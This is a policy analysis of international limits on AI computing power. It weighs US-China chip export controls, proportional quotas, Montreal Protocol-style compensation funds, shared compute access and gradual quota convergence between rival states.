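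The case for preserving America's lead over China is partly about safety. If Bessent is right that China is willing to discuss limits because it is behind, a smaller lead would make it harder for America to negotiate them. An American government also has reason not to trust a rival with equal power. But a rule designed to preserve America's lead gives China little reason to help enforce it.

Academics at Fudan University, who do not write as officials, explain the Chinese objection clearly. They say China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip purchases "as a substitute for fair market access", or to build critical infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable or insecure. During the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or some 750,000 in total. Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan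 article appeared on 25 May. The academics blame this partly on the American conditions, including testing in the United States, which China fears could be used to tamper with the chips.

The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power brought a sharper reaction from Chinese industry. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP that the chip restrictions and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying the outputs of American models amounted to a short-term "total lockdown". He said the pressure had made everyone more determined to switch to Chinese chips. Such a switch would eventually reduce America's power to set limits by controlling supply. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is using its own for the next generation of its Qwen models.

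Developing countries have mostly asked for access rather than objected to quotas, because nobody has offered them a quota. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said governance should include access for the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. A quota based on existing holdings would leave many of these countries with very little. If a country has 500 of the world's 30 million H100-equivalents and the total is allowed to grow by 10%, its proportional share of the increase is 50.

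### Offers to states that hold less

The Montreal Protocol made its limits easier to accept through its Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries meet the cost of switching to other chemicals. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *An Unparalleled Opportunity for Copenhagen* says that these countries generally view the fund positively, and that the G-77 group and China used it as a model when they asked for a new fund in the climate talks. The agency puts the protocol's climate benefit from 1990 to 2010 at about 134 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, at a cost of less than two cents a tonne, which comes to under $2.7 billion.

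Payments on that scale would be small compared with the nearly $1 trillion a year the world spends on AI data centres and chips, and a country that gives up computing power can't switch to a substitute as a refrigerator factory can. Payments might still persuade a small country with no realistic prospect of building large data centres. Congress seems very unlikely to pay China to stay behind, or China to take the money.

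Shared access costs less because the chips stay where they are. A poor country could have a guaranteed amount of computing time in foreign data centres. The MIRI draft and Plan A both offer access as a reason to join. For many countries, this would be better than owning chips, since they would not have to supply the electricity or replace the hardware.

But the host can take the access away. Chinese companies rented foreign data centres because they couldn't buy the best chips, and then Washington required a licence for renting too. A state that had seen this would probably want some of the chips on its own territory, or at least contracts with several suppliers in countries that rarely act together.

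Gradual convergence would give states that hold less a growing share instead of a promise. Suppose the total stays at 1,100 units while State A's quota falls from 1,000 by 45 units a year and State B's rises from 100 by the same amount. After ten years, each has 550. If at least 8% of A's stock wears out each year, A can meet its quota by leaving some worn-out units unreplaced and never has to scrap a working one. AI chips are probably retired faster than that at present. Convergence also makes it less worthwhile to rush to build before the counting date. If B builds early and starts with 183 units instead of 100, its advantage shrinks every year and is gone by the tenth.

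Plan A, under which China's share of computing power grows, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse. But Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". He argues that both governments could fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead.

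Forethought shares the American side of this worry. Even if both countries destroyed their data centres after a breach and returned China to its old disadvantage in chips, China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and, most likely, about making chips. Its industrial strength might then let it win the race, which Forethought thinks would probably end in a single global dictatorship. Forethought calls this objection far from decisive, because Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more, but it would like versions that do more to maintain the present balance.

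One such version could stop the convergence early, for example by letting the American lead fall from 7:1 to 4:1 over ten years and then fixing it there. China would have a larger share than it does now, and the United States would keep a lead that it could defend to Congress. Japan accepted a fixed inferior ratio in 1922 but had rejected it by 1934, so China might later reject this one too. The parties could agree to renegotiate the ratio after the ten years, but China might use that time to build factories that would make its demand for a better ratio hard to refuse.
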